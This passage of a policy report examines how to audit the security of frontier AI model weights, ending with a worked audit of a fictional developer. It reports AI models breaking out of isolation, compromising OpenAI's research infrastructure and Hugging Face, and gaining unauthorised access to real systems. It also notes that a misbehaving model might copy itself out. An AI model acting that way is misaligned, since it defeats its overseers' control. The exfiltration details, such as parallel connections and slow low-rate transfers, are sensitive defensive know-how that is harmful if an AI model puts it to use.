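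| Devices | Only approved software runs on employees' devices; only approved devices can sign in to systems with weights | General device controls | Exceptions, for example for researchers |
| Storage | Technical blocks on saving weights outside the company's perimeter | Encryption in storage and in transit | Whether the company knows of every copy |
| Logging | Central logs with automated anomaly detection | Detailed logs; continuous monitoring | Which events the logs contain, and how long the company keeps them |

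Whether a control works can depend on the missing details. Transferring a two-terabyte copy of a model out takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but almost two days at 100 megabits per second. Security staff might stop the slower transfer if an alert reaches them and the thief isn't using several routes at once. Anthropic claims only that its limits make large thefts slower and easier to detect.

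The rule on approved software has a similar gap. A laptop that runs only approved programs should block most malware, even if an employee opens it by mistake. But researchers write new code every day, and a script run by an approved program such as Python may escape the check. An auditor could try to run both a harmless unapproved program and a harmless script.

Anthropic is unusually open about the attackers it does not claim to stop. These are state-sponsored programmes that specifically target it, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as people with persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it covers the employees best placed to copy the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees, so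 on this point Anthropic was aiming below SL3. OpenAI's public framework does not name the attackers its controls should stop.

Anthropic removed an appendix and part of its description of the two-person approval rule from the public version of its report, citing public safety. If the missing text describes exceptions to the rule, publishing it would help an attacker, but an auditor would need to see it.

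Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy listed specific controls that each level required. The company found the lists "overly rigid" and now defines the levels mainly by their goals. This lets Anthropic replace a weak control without rewriting its policy, but it gives an auditor fewer fixed requirements to check. The ten controls in the February report are examples of what Anthropic does, and it has not promised to keep all of them.

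The report also shows that an audit would have to cover cloud companies as well as Anthropic. In February, Anthropic's main models ran on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service, and versions for the US government ran on Amazon's classified clouds. The public text leaves out which of the ten controls the cloud companies operate.

### Changes announced since the summer

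OpenAI began adding stricter measures, including "enhanced protection and encryption of model weights", while developing its Astra model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Its May framework had already listed encryption, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI added.

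OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, mainly covers how the company contains its models, tests their alignment and prevents misuse. One of the measures, training frontier models without live internet access, would also remove one way to exfiltrate the weights.

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, partly to strengthen the protection of its weights, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also begun to require computing clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific security incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company is unlikely to delay a major product over security it considers good enough,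 so the delay is better evidence of how Anthropic views its defences than any list of controls.

Incidents have tested one of the published claims, OpenAI's statement in its May framework that its models run in isolated environments with restricted outbound connections. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' other safeguards for the evaluations, but the isolation was still supposed to hold. There is no sign that weights left the company. But copies of weights are stored on researchers' servers, among other places, so an auditor would want to know which systems the models reached.

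### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Both companies cite general security standards that thousands of ordinary businesses use. SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the US accounting profession. The report always covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality and availability. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

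ISO 27001 is an international standard for running a security programme. A certification body checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report could be good evidence of how well a company protects its model weights, since the auditor tests samples of records from the whole audit period and lists any exceptions. But the company chooses which systems the report covers, as it does for an ISO 27001 certificate. It could obtain both for the service its customers use and leave out the cluster where it trains its next model.

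OpenAI writes that its security programme protects model weights, and that SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification help to validate its controls. The audits and certification plausibly cover some weights, but the programme may be broader than the part that outsiders examined. They are more likely to cover weights on the servers that answer customers than training snapshots or researchers' copies. Anthropic claims less in its passage on weights, where it says it has attempted to "broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. This wording doesn't establish whether Anthropic holds a certificate.

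A regulator could settle the question by asking for three documents: the system description in the SOC 2 report, the scope of the ISO certificate, and the "statement of applicability", which lists the ISO controls the company uses and justifies any it leaves out. Companies usually show SOC 2 reports only to customers and others who agree to keep them confidential.

Neither standard specifies how strong an attacker the company must withstand, so a company could pass with no exceptions and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence agency. ISO 27001 does require a risk assessment, and an auditor can check whether it covers theft of weights by a state and what the company decided to do about that risk.

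### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed published reviews based on confidential material come from METR. METR began with a pilot in 2025, after Anthropic had argued there was very little risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. A reviewer with both versions can judge whether the redactions hide anything that weakens the argument. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

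METR came closest to examining weight security when it reviewed the same kind of argument about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report has an appendix on weight security, so METR could read about the controls, but it does not appear to have tested them. The controls mattered to the argument because a misbehaving model might try to copy itself out of the company. Overall, METR found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

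METR was more critical in May 2026. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one section of Anthropic's February report, where the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR had seen non-public material, including five passages missing from the public version, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the argument. Among other things, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and framing of a survey about how people used the model. The review did not cover the ten controls on weights, which are in the same report.

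The May review is encouraging in one respect, because METR published an unfavourable conclusion about a company whose cooperation it needs. It also shows why outsiders should not accept the weight-security appendix on trust, since Anthropic had presented its case on automated research in similar detail and a reviewer with better access found that case inadequate.

In the autumn METR returned to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and this time it reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. WPXI reports that METR found progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers of the assessment have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

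METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot study of the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states at the start that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. An audit of weight security would need a similar statement.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, METR's next planned work at the company included an independent review of incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This review is an investigation of past incidents, and it concerns what the models did rather than who could copy their weights.

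### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company was "actually following" the practices it claimed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge that month.

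Six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House, agreeing to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection systems work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The controls it describes cover dangerous capabilities and models that hack other systems, but not theft of weights.

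In November, OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive source code, training data, technical documents and model checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. Their assignments concern alignment, monitoring and the quality of OpenAI's own evaluations, and none includes checking who else can copy a checkpoint.

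The assessors' access is also narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

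These limits would matter even more in a security audit. Policies and settings show how the company intends to control access, but the people who run the servers know what happens in practice, such as staff sharing a password or skipping an approval step at weekends. An engineer who has to go through management before speaking to an auditor may decide not to mention such problems.

Some of the terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI would suit an audit of weights. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.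 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

### Current practice on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues proposed their four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026, before most of these reviews. The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company; conclusions mainly about particular systems | The best current practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
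| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider checks than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's reviews of Anthropic's written arguments fit AAL-1 best. METR saw confidential evidence, but Anthropic supplied most of it and had framed the argument under review. The autumn assessment has one feature of AAL-2, the use of internal data and staff interviews, but it addressed a single question rather than risks across the company. OpenAI's assessors also have deeper access but a narrow assignment.

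No published review supports a rating of weight security at any level. Brundage and colleagues include model theft among the risks an audit should cover, so the gap comes from what companies have asked outsiders to examine. The confidential assessments that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 may have tested the controls thoroughly, but nobody has published their methods or findings.

An audit at AAL-2 would have to cover more than the servers behind a company's public products. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine models in internal use too, and to set their own criteria rather than only validate an approach the company has chosen. They also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding about access to Anthropic's old clusters should lapse for any model the company moves to a restricted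 cluster.

### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were using its models without permission. The fullest account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report. A few workers at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model over the internet. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable at the time.

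The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it led to Mythos Preview, which was running without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. According to the company, nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into its core networks.

The contractors could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access. They would still have kept any dangerous answers they had already received.

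According to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog, two of Anthropic's later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights and differ only in their filters, which are broader in Fable 5. Fable 5 is open to the public, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected users. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have Mythos 5.

An auditor could have confirmed that all ten controls in Anthropic's February report were working and still missed the flaw. The two-person rule would not have stopped the contractors, because they did not need to read the weights. Limits on outbound data would not have stopped them either, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. The most relevant control on the list rejects requests for sensitive resources from unapproved network locations. It would have helped only if Anthropic applied it to the models' online interface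 and the contractors were connecting from an unapproved location.

The audit would have had to test the control that limits which models a vendor's staff can reach. An auditor could sign in with an ordinary contractor's account, try to obtain a key with wider permissions, and use it to call a model outside that contractor's work. The auditor could also compare every request from vendors' accounts with the list of models each vendor was supposed to use. Anthropic learned of the problem from a tip after several weeks, so apparently either its own monitoring did not make that comparison or nobody acted on the result.

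The timing of a test would have mattered as much as its method. A test on one random day of the year would have had about a 4 per cent chance of falling within the two weeks when Mythos Preview was exposed. It would have had a somewhat better chance of finding the flaw itself, which existed for longer. Anthropic could have avoided relying on luck by repeating the test whenever it added a model to a system that vendors could use.

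## A worked audit of one developer's model weights

Larkfield AI is a hypothetical developer, and its records and audit findings below are fictional. It has trained a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Each parameter takes up two bytes, so a complete copy is two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive.

The auditor first needs a standard. NIST is still developing security controls for AI systems, including model weights, so for now the auditor combines Larkfield's own published framework with the EU Code of Practice and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which contains procedures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, for auditing companies that train models. Larkfield aims to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees, roughly RAND's SL3, so the auditor judges each weakness by what those attackers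 could do with it.

### Scope and the inventory of copies

The audit covers every place where someone could obtain a complete set of weights, including cloud storage, partners' data centres and the cupboard where staff keep broken drives. The auditor counts any complete set in one place as a copy, even if it is spread over several drives or stored at lower precision. Rounding each parameter to four bits shrinks the file to half a terabyte, and the model usually still works well. If Larkfield's definition covered only exact duplicates, that file would be outside the audit.

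Larkfield's registry lists nine copies:

| Type of copy | Number | Location | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 2 | Larkfield's servers; a cloud company | Which of the cloud company's staff can reach the storage? |
| Training checkpoints | 2 | Training cluster | Does anyone still need them? |
| Fine-tuned versions | 2 | Research cluster | Does either lack the usual safeguards? |
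| Backups | 2 | Two separate sites | Who can decrypt them? |
| Partner's copy | 1 | A customer's data centre | Has Larkfield ever checked the partner's logs? |

Checkpoints can be several times larger than the final model because they also hold values needed to resume training. A thief can copy the weights without those values, so the auditor treats each checkpoint as another 2-terabyte target.

To check that the registry is complete, the auditor compares it with records that other teams keep for their own purposes. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a similar check of model inventories against training logs and deployment systems. The auditor also searches storage for files with the same digital fingerprint as the registered weights. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents. Lower-precision copies have different fingerprints, so the auditor also has to look for large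 files of the right format and size.

Before the search begins, the auditor hides ten dummy weight files to test how much the search misses. It finds nine. The tenth was split into small pieces inside a research dataset, so the search could also have missed real copies of Larkfield's weights.

Partners that host a developer's models need the same scrutiny as the developer. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it required such partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval for access. Larkfield's contract with its partner has a similar clause, but nobody at Larkfield has asked to see the logs. The auditor requests them, along with Larkfield's list of exceptions to its security rules, which is a good place to start testing because it shows where staff already work around a control.

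### Access logging

Larkfield's policy requires a log entry for every session in which a person or program reads weights. The auditor tests the policy in four ways:

| Subject | Requirement | Evidence | Test | Hypothetical finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Log successful and failed reads by people, programs and AI agents | Logging policy; lists of accounts and agents | Have one of each open a dummy weights file | Fourteen agents share one account |
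| Tamper resistance | Prevent anyone who can read weights from altering the log; raise an alert if logging stops | Log permissions; records of who opened the logs | Try to delete a test entry; switch off logging on one server | The deletion fails, but no alert follows when logging stops |
| Review | Investigate alerts about weights within an hour | Alerts and the action staff took | Trace a sample of alerts to a decision | Staff closed six alerts without giving a reason |
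| Response | Stop unauthorised copying | Alert settings; on-call rota | Copy a dummy file at 3 a.m. on a Sunday | An alert appears in 11 minutes, but nobody opens it for 19 hours |

Larkfield's agents write code, start training runs and test models, and some need the weights for this work. Because the agents share an account, investigators could not tell which agent copied a file or who gave it the task. Each log entry should identify the agent, the model running it, the task, and the person or program that started it.

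Even a company that monitors its agents can leave gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring concentrated on the work it considered most risky and did not cover every training run or every use of a model with tools. Larkfield's auditor therefore compares the agents listed in the log with those that Larkfield's computing clusters have run.

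To make tampering visible, Larkfield's log gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. But an administrator who controlled the whole system could recalculate them all, so the auditor asks Larkfield to send the latest fingerprint every few minutes to a separate system that its storage administrators cannot reach.

The one-hour target for reviews resembles OpenAI's practice for suspicious behaviour by its models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

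For the response test, the auditor fills the dummy file with random numbers and gives it the name and format of real weights. Only one senior manager knows about the test and can call it off if staff start shutting down important systems. The alert works, but it goes to an engineer who is on holiday, and the rota lists no substitute. The auditor would have missed this by reviewing only the alert settings.

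The same idea can provide permanent protection. Anthropic has reported using honeypots, decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Larkfield could leave dummy files in its storage and treat any attempt to read one as a possible intrusion. These tests assume that the attacker already has access, whereas bank regulators' threat-led tests also require the testers to break in.

### Sampling and whole-log analysis

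Larkfield's staff made 2,400 requests to read weights in the past year, and each needed a second person's approval. The auditor checks 59 approvals at random, which gives about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding at least one invalid approval if 5 per cent of all approvals are invalid. All 59 are valid, which is good evidence that staff usually follow the rule. But 5 per cent of 2,400 is 120, so dozens of requests without valid approval could remain undetected.

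To look for a single theft, the auditor uses software to check all one million entries in Larkfield's log of reads for the past 90 days. If one entry is illegitimate, a random sample of 59 has about a 0.006 per cent chance of including it.

Under the software's exact rules, each read by a person must match an approval that was valid at the time, and each read by a program must match a scheduled job on a registered machine. The software matches 999,340 entries and leaves 660 unmatched. Staff trace 659 of these to a server whose clock was seven minutes slow, which made reads appear to happen before the jobs that caused them. In the remaining entry, a maintenance account copied the weights to an unregistered workstation.

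A program that looked only for unusual behaviour would be harder to use here. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of legitimate reads, reviewers would have to check about 1,000 false alarms. Such a program can still help detect thefts that break no fixed rule, for example if an approved researcher reads far more than a project needs.

Software cannot find a read of the weights that the log never recorded. Larkfield encrypts its stored weights, so the auditor compares the log with the records of the system that holds the encryption keys. If that system released a key and the log has no matching read, either logging failed or someone bypassed it. The Cloud Security Alliance also wants auditors to check that records of key use can be traced to particular models.

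### Outbound limits

An intruder who can read the weights still has to get the file out. Larkfield limits outgoing traffic from its research cluster to 1 megabyte per second. Anthropic introduced a preliminary form of this type of control in 2025.

The transfer time is the size of the file divided by the total outbound rate:

| Total outbound rate | Full 2-terabyte copy | Half-terabyte copy at lower precision |
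|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 20 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 40 seconds |

Staff have to detect and stop a transfer before a usable copy has left. Larkfield reviews its outbound traffic once a week. At 1 megabyte per second, about 605 gigabytes can leave between reviews, which is less than a third of the full file but more than the lower-precision copy. A review every 15 days, the interval that US grid rules set for logs on the most important systems, would allow 1.3 terabytes to leave. Larkfield therefore needs daily reviews as well as immediate alerts. At 100 gigabits per second, no human review would be fast enough, so the system would have to block the transfer automatically.

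The auditor tests the limit by sending random data to a server outside the cluster. A single connection stays at 1 megabyte per second, but 20 simultaneous connections reach a total of 20 megabytes per second because the limit applies to each connection separately. At that speed, an attacker could send out a lower-precision copy of the weights in seven hours. In the Sunday test, nobody opened the alert for 19 hours.

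A patient thief could use only a tenth of the permitted rate, taking 58 days to copy out the half-terabyte file or 231 days for the full file. Only 8.6 gigabytes would go out each day, which might look like normal research traffic. The auditor asks Larkfield to add up the data sent to each destination over many months. Larkfield deletes its traffic logs after 90 days, so it would lose the records of the start of the longer theft before the thief had finished.

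The most demanding published design is in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft for defence against the most capable states. It calls for hardware to enforce a fixed limit on outgoing data, so the limit holds even if an intruder controls the software. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. The draft also calls for regular tests that try to get data out, but lets each organisation choose the interval. Larkfield's auditor recommends testing monthly and after any change to the network.

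This design works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. A limit of 1 megabyte per second allows roughly 250,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, which is ample for a research cluster but may be too little for a popular public service. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests reducing the traffic, for example by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the protected area. Larkfield will probably still need a higher limit on its public servers, with faster alerts to compensate.

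Network limits do not stop someone from walking out with a hard drive, so the auditor also checks whether servers accept unregistered drives and whether guards compare the serial numbers of drives leaving the building with an approved list.

### Contingency planning

Larkfield has a 60-page contingency plan, most of it about fires and power cuts. The auditor reads it and then asks staff to rehearse four situations:

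| Situation | What the plan must cover | Rehearsal | Hypothetical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected theft | Who cuts connections, preserves evidence and alerts the authorities | Give staff a log showing 600 gigabytes sent to an unknown address | They cut the connection in 25 minutes but then reinstall the server, erasing evidence |
| Lost keys | How to decrypt the backups without the main key system | Rebuild a test key | Too few of the people needed are available |
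| Insider | How to remove anyone's access, including an administrator's | Suspend a volunteer engineer | The account closes in four minutes, but a temporary cloud login works for 11 hours |
| Halted cluster | How to stop machines safely and restart them with normal approvals | Stop and restart a test cluster | A crash file contains unencrypted weights |

In the theft exercise, staff assume that the 600 gigabytes stolen are an incomplete copy because the full file is 2 terabytes. They could equally be a complete copy at lower precision. The plan should tell staff to work out which version of the model was on the server, whether it lacked safeguards and whether the intruder could still reach other copies. Staff can then warn the authorities about what the stolen model can do.

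The auditor has little to compare the developer's theft response plan with. RAND's study did not cover the aftermath of a theft, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked playbooks for AI security incidents third among the most cost-effective priorities. Until the field agrees on a playbook, auditors will have to judge a plan mainly by how well staff carry it out.

Larkfield protects its backup key by dividing it into five shares and giving each to a different person. Rebuilding the key takes any three shares, so the company can lose two, and a thief has to obtain three. When the auditor asks Larkfield to rehearse rebuilding the key, two of the five people have left the company without handing over their shares and a third is on leave, so only two are at work. Larkfield should replace the shares whenever one of the five leaves, because three former employees might otherwise be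 able to rebuild the key.

The insider exercise fails because closing an account does not end logins the cloud system has already issued. At Anthropic, staff access to weights expires automatically after a limited period. Larkfield does the same but set the period at 12 hours. A shorter period would help, as would a way to cancel every active login at once. The auditor also checks who approves requests. If the same two friends always approve each other's requests, a two-person rule offers little protection, so Larkfield should rotate the approvers.

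Halting a cluster is a realistic exercise. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume, and a significant number of types were still paused weeks later. Delays like these put pressure on staff to move weights to another cluster or skip an approval, so Larkfield's rehearsal has to include restarting the cluster.

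The crash file is a less obvious problem. Servers decrypt weights in memory before using them. When one of Larkfield's test servers crashes, it saves the contents of its memory to disk to help engineers find the fault. The crash file therefore holds an unencrypted partial copy of the weights, which is missing from Larkfield's registry. Larkfield should turn off crash files on servers that handle weights, or encrypt them and delete them after use.

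#### Why more backups are not always safer

Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to verify that a developer keeps copies of important models in different regions, so that it can recover from a local disaster. For weights, each additional copy is also another target. Suppose every copy has a 5 per cent chance of being lost in a given year and a 1 per cent chance of theft, and that these events are independent:

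| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that someone steals at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 4 | Less than 0.001% | 3.9% |

The second copy reduces the chance of total loss by almost five percentage points and adds one point to the risk of theft. The third reduces the chance of total loss by only about a quarter of a point and adds about another point to the risk of theft. These probabilities are illustrative, and one fire or software fault could destroy several copies at once. Still, Larkfield should have to justify each backup, and each one needs the same protection as the model in use.

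A good rehearsal shows that staff can restore a working model from a backup without weakening security. They compare its fingerprint with the original's and check that it performs as expected. The auditor looks at how long this took, who approved each step, and whether the logs recorded it. Staff must also destroy any temporary copies they made.

The outbound limit can slow recovery. If Larkfield's backup site also allows only 1 megabyte per second out, sending the full file back would take 23 days. Staff might be tempted to lift the limit in an emergency, which an attacker could be waiting for. Larkfield instead plans to send an encrypted drive by courier and the key separately. The drive holds a new copy of the weights, so staff add it to the registry and later record its destruction.

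### Secure deletion

The current US guide to deleting data is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which replaced a 2014 version. NIST's July 2025 draft of the guide defined sanitisation as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". A deletion method that would stop a burglar who finds an old drive can therefore fail against an intelligence agency with a laboratory.

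Larkfield's policy requires staff to register every copy, destroy it when nobody needs it, and keep a certificate. The auditor collects the registry, the certificates and the results of the storage search, then compares the totals:

| | Copies |
|---|---|
| Made since training began | 40 |
| Recorded as destroyed | 31 |
| Should remain | 9 |
| Found | 12 |
| Unexplained | 3 |

The auditor also has to match the copies individually. If one of the nine registered copies had disappeared and the search had found four unknown ones, the total would still be 12 and the difference would still be three. At Larkfield, all nine registered copies are where they should be, so the auditor can concentrate on the other three:

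- A researcher's workstation holds a lower-precision copy that was never registered. It came from the file that the maintenance account copied in the one unexplained log entry.
- A cloud storage system made an automatic backup of a checkpoint. Staff deleted the original but didn't know about the backup.
- A failed drive is in a cupboard, waiting to go back to the manufacturer. A technician recorded it as destroyed after removing it from the server.

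Larkfield had therefore made 42 copies and destroyed 30. Its registry missed two of the copies, and one of its destruction records was false. This explains the 12 copies found, but someone could still have copied the weights again from the workstation. The auditor asks for that machine's logs before anyone wipes it.

#### Checking that a deletion worked

A data-erasure certificate is reliable only if the erasure was properly checked. According to Blancco, which sells data-erasure products, the new US guide distinguishes verification, which confirms that the deletion process finished successfully, from validation, which confirms that it made the data unrecoverable. A certificate should also give the drive's serial number and the erasure method. Larkfield's certificates contain only a date and a technician's name, so the auditor can't match them to particular drives.

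For working drives, the auditor picks a sample of those Larkfield has already wiped and asks a specialist to try to recover data from them. This works only if Larkfield still has the drives. If it shreds them, the auditor has to rely on serial numbers, video or a witness.

Larkfield cannot wipe the failed drive by ordinary means because the drive no longer responds to commands. A repair company might still be able to read it, so returning it under warranty could give the weights to an outsider. Larkfield should physically destroy the drive, since losing the warranty claim would cost a tiny fraction of what it cost to train the model.

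If a copy is encrypted, Larkfield can destroy the key instead, even if the drive is broken. But if three of the five backup shares survive, their holders can rebuild the key. Larkfield also uses a single key for several copies of its model, so destroying the key to get rid of one copy would make the others useless. The auditor recommends a separate key for each copy.

To test the method, an engineer encrypts a dummy file, destroys its key, and tries to recover the key from every backup and administrator account. The engineer succeeds, because Larkfield's key system keeps deleted keys for 30 days in case someone deleted one by mistake. That delay is sensible for most data, but for weights the certificate should give the date when the key becomes unrecoverable, and Larkfield should keep counting the copy until then.

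#### Cloud storage and partners' copies

Larkfield cannot shred a cloud company's drives, which also hold other customers' data. NIST (2025) says the draft revision of its guide includes "logical sanitization" to account for modern storage such as the cloud. In practice, Larkfield has to delete the file and its automatic backups through the cloud company's software, and destroy the key.

The keys may also be outside Larkfield's control. According to NIST (2025), the final guide clarifies when relying on externally managed keys may be acceptable. If the cloud company manages the key, the auditor needs that company's records to confirm that every copy was destroyed. Larkfield would have a stronger case if it managed the key itself, because the encrypted data left on the cloud company's drives would then be useless without Larkfield's help.

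Partners can cause similar problems when a contract ends. Larkfield's contract requires its partner to "return or delete" the model, but a partner can return a digital file and still have a copy. The auditor recommends requiring the partner to delete the model, certify the deletion and provide its access logs for the entire contract.

#### When the law requires evidence to be kept

The EU Code of Practice requires a company to keep documentation about its model for at least ten years, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This duty covers documents, so Larkfield can destroy old weights and keep the record of what they were, where they were stored and how staff deleted them.

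A lawsuit or criminal investigation could require Larkfield to keep the weights themselves, but other legal cases could force it to give them up. Nee warns in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that companies may face orders to give up models, and cites the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

If Larkfield has to preserve a model, it should keep as few copies as the law allows, normally one. Staff can store each copy offline under its own key and record the legal reason in the registry, with a date for lawyers to review whether the copy is still needed. Investigators may also need an exact image of the drive in the researcher's workstation. That image would be another copy of the weights, so they should register it, store it the same way, and destroy it when the case is over.

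### Findings, deadlines and the retest

The auditor reports the three unexplained copies on the day the search finds them, because waiting for the final report would leave them exposed for weeks. For the other findings, the auditor rates the risk and agrees on a deadline and a responsible manager. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) similarly recommends ranking findings by risk, assigning an owner to each, escalating delays and checking that repairs work.

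A critical finding means an attacker within the scope of the audit may already have the weights, or could obtain them without defeating another control. A high finding means one further failure could lead to theft or prevent recovery. A medium finding means a failure would be harder to detect or prove.

| Hypothetical finding | Grade | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies outside the registry's control | Critical | Secure them in 24 hours; report on possible further copying in 7 days | Repeat the search with new dummy files |
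| Outbound limit applies to each connection separately | High | Block extra connections in 48 hours; limit total traffic in 30 days | Send data by several routes at once |
| Nobody answered the Sunday alert | High | Add a second on-call engineer in 7 days | Copy another dummy file at an unannounced time |
| No alert when logging stops | High | 14 days | Switch off logging on a different server |
| Not enough people to rebuild the backup key | High | Issue new shares in 14 days | Rebuild a test key with one person absent |
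| Cloud logins continue after suspension | High | 30 days | Suspend another volunteer |
| Crash files contain weights | High | Switch them off in 7 days | Stop a test server and search its disks |
| Agents share an account | Medium | 60 days | Trace one agent's read to the person who started it |
| Certificates do not identify drives | Medium | 30 days | Match new certificates to drives and check for recoverable data |

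The two high-severity findings, on outbound traffic and unanswered alerts, are more serious together. An intruder who already had access to decrypted weights could send out a lower-precision copy over many connections on a Sunday, before anyone opened the alert. The auditor therefore asks for a temporary block within 48 hours rather than waiting for the permanent repair.

Larkfield sends evidence as it completes each repair, and the auditor returns after 90 days to repeat the tests with different accounts, times and servers, because staff might otherwise fix only the example in the report. New approval rules also need to be in use long enough to produce enough records to check. If Larkfield has had only 20 requests since changing a rule, checking all 20 would give a 64 per cent chance of seeing a problem that affects 5 per cent of requests on average.

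If the second search finds another unregistered copy, securing that copy will not be enough to close the finding. Larkfield will also have to explain how staff could still make unregistered copies, and its board will have to decide whether research on the weights can continue while that remains possible.

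## What carries over from other sectors and what does not

The seven cases differ in who carries out the audit, what the auditor sees and what happens when an organisation fails.

| Case | Auditor | Who pays | How often | Main evidence | Power to compel repairs | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
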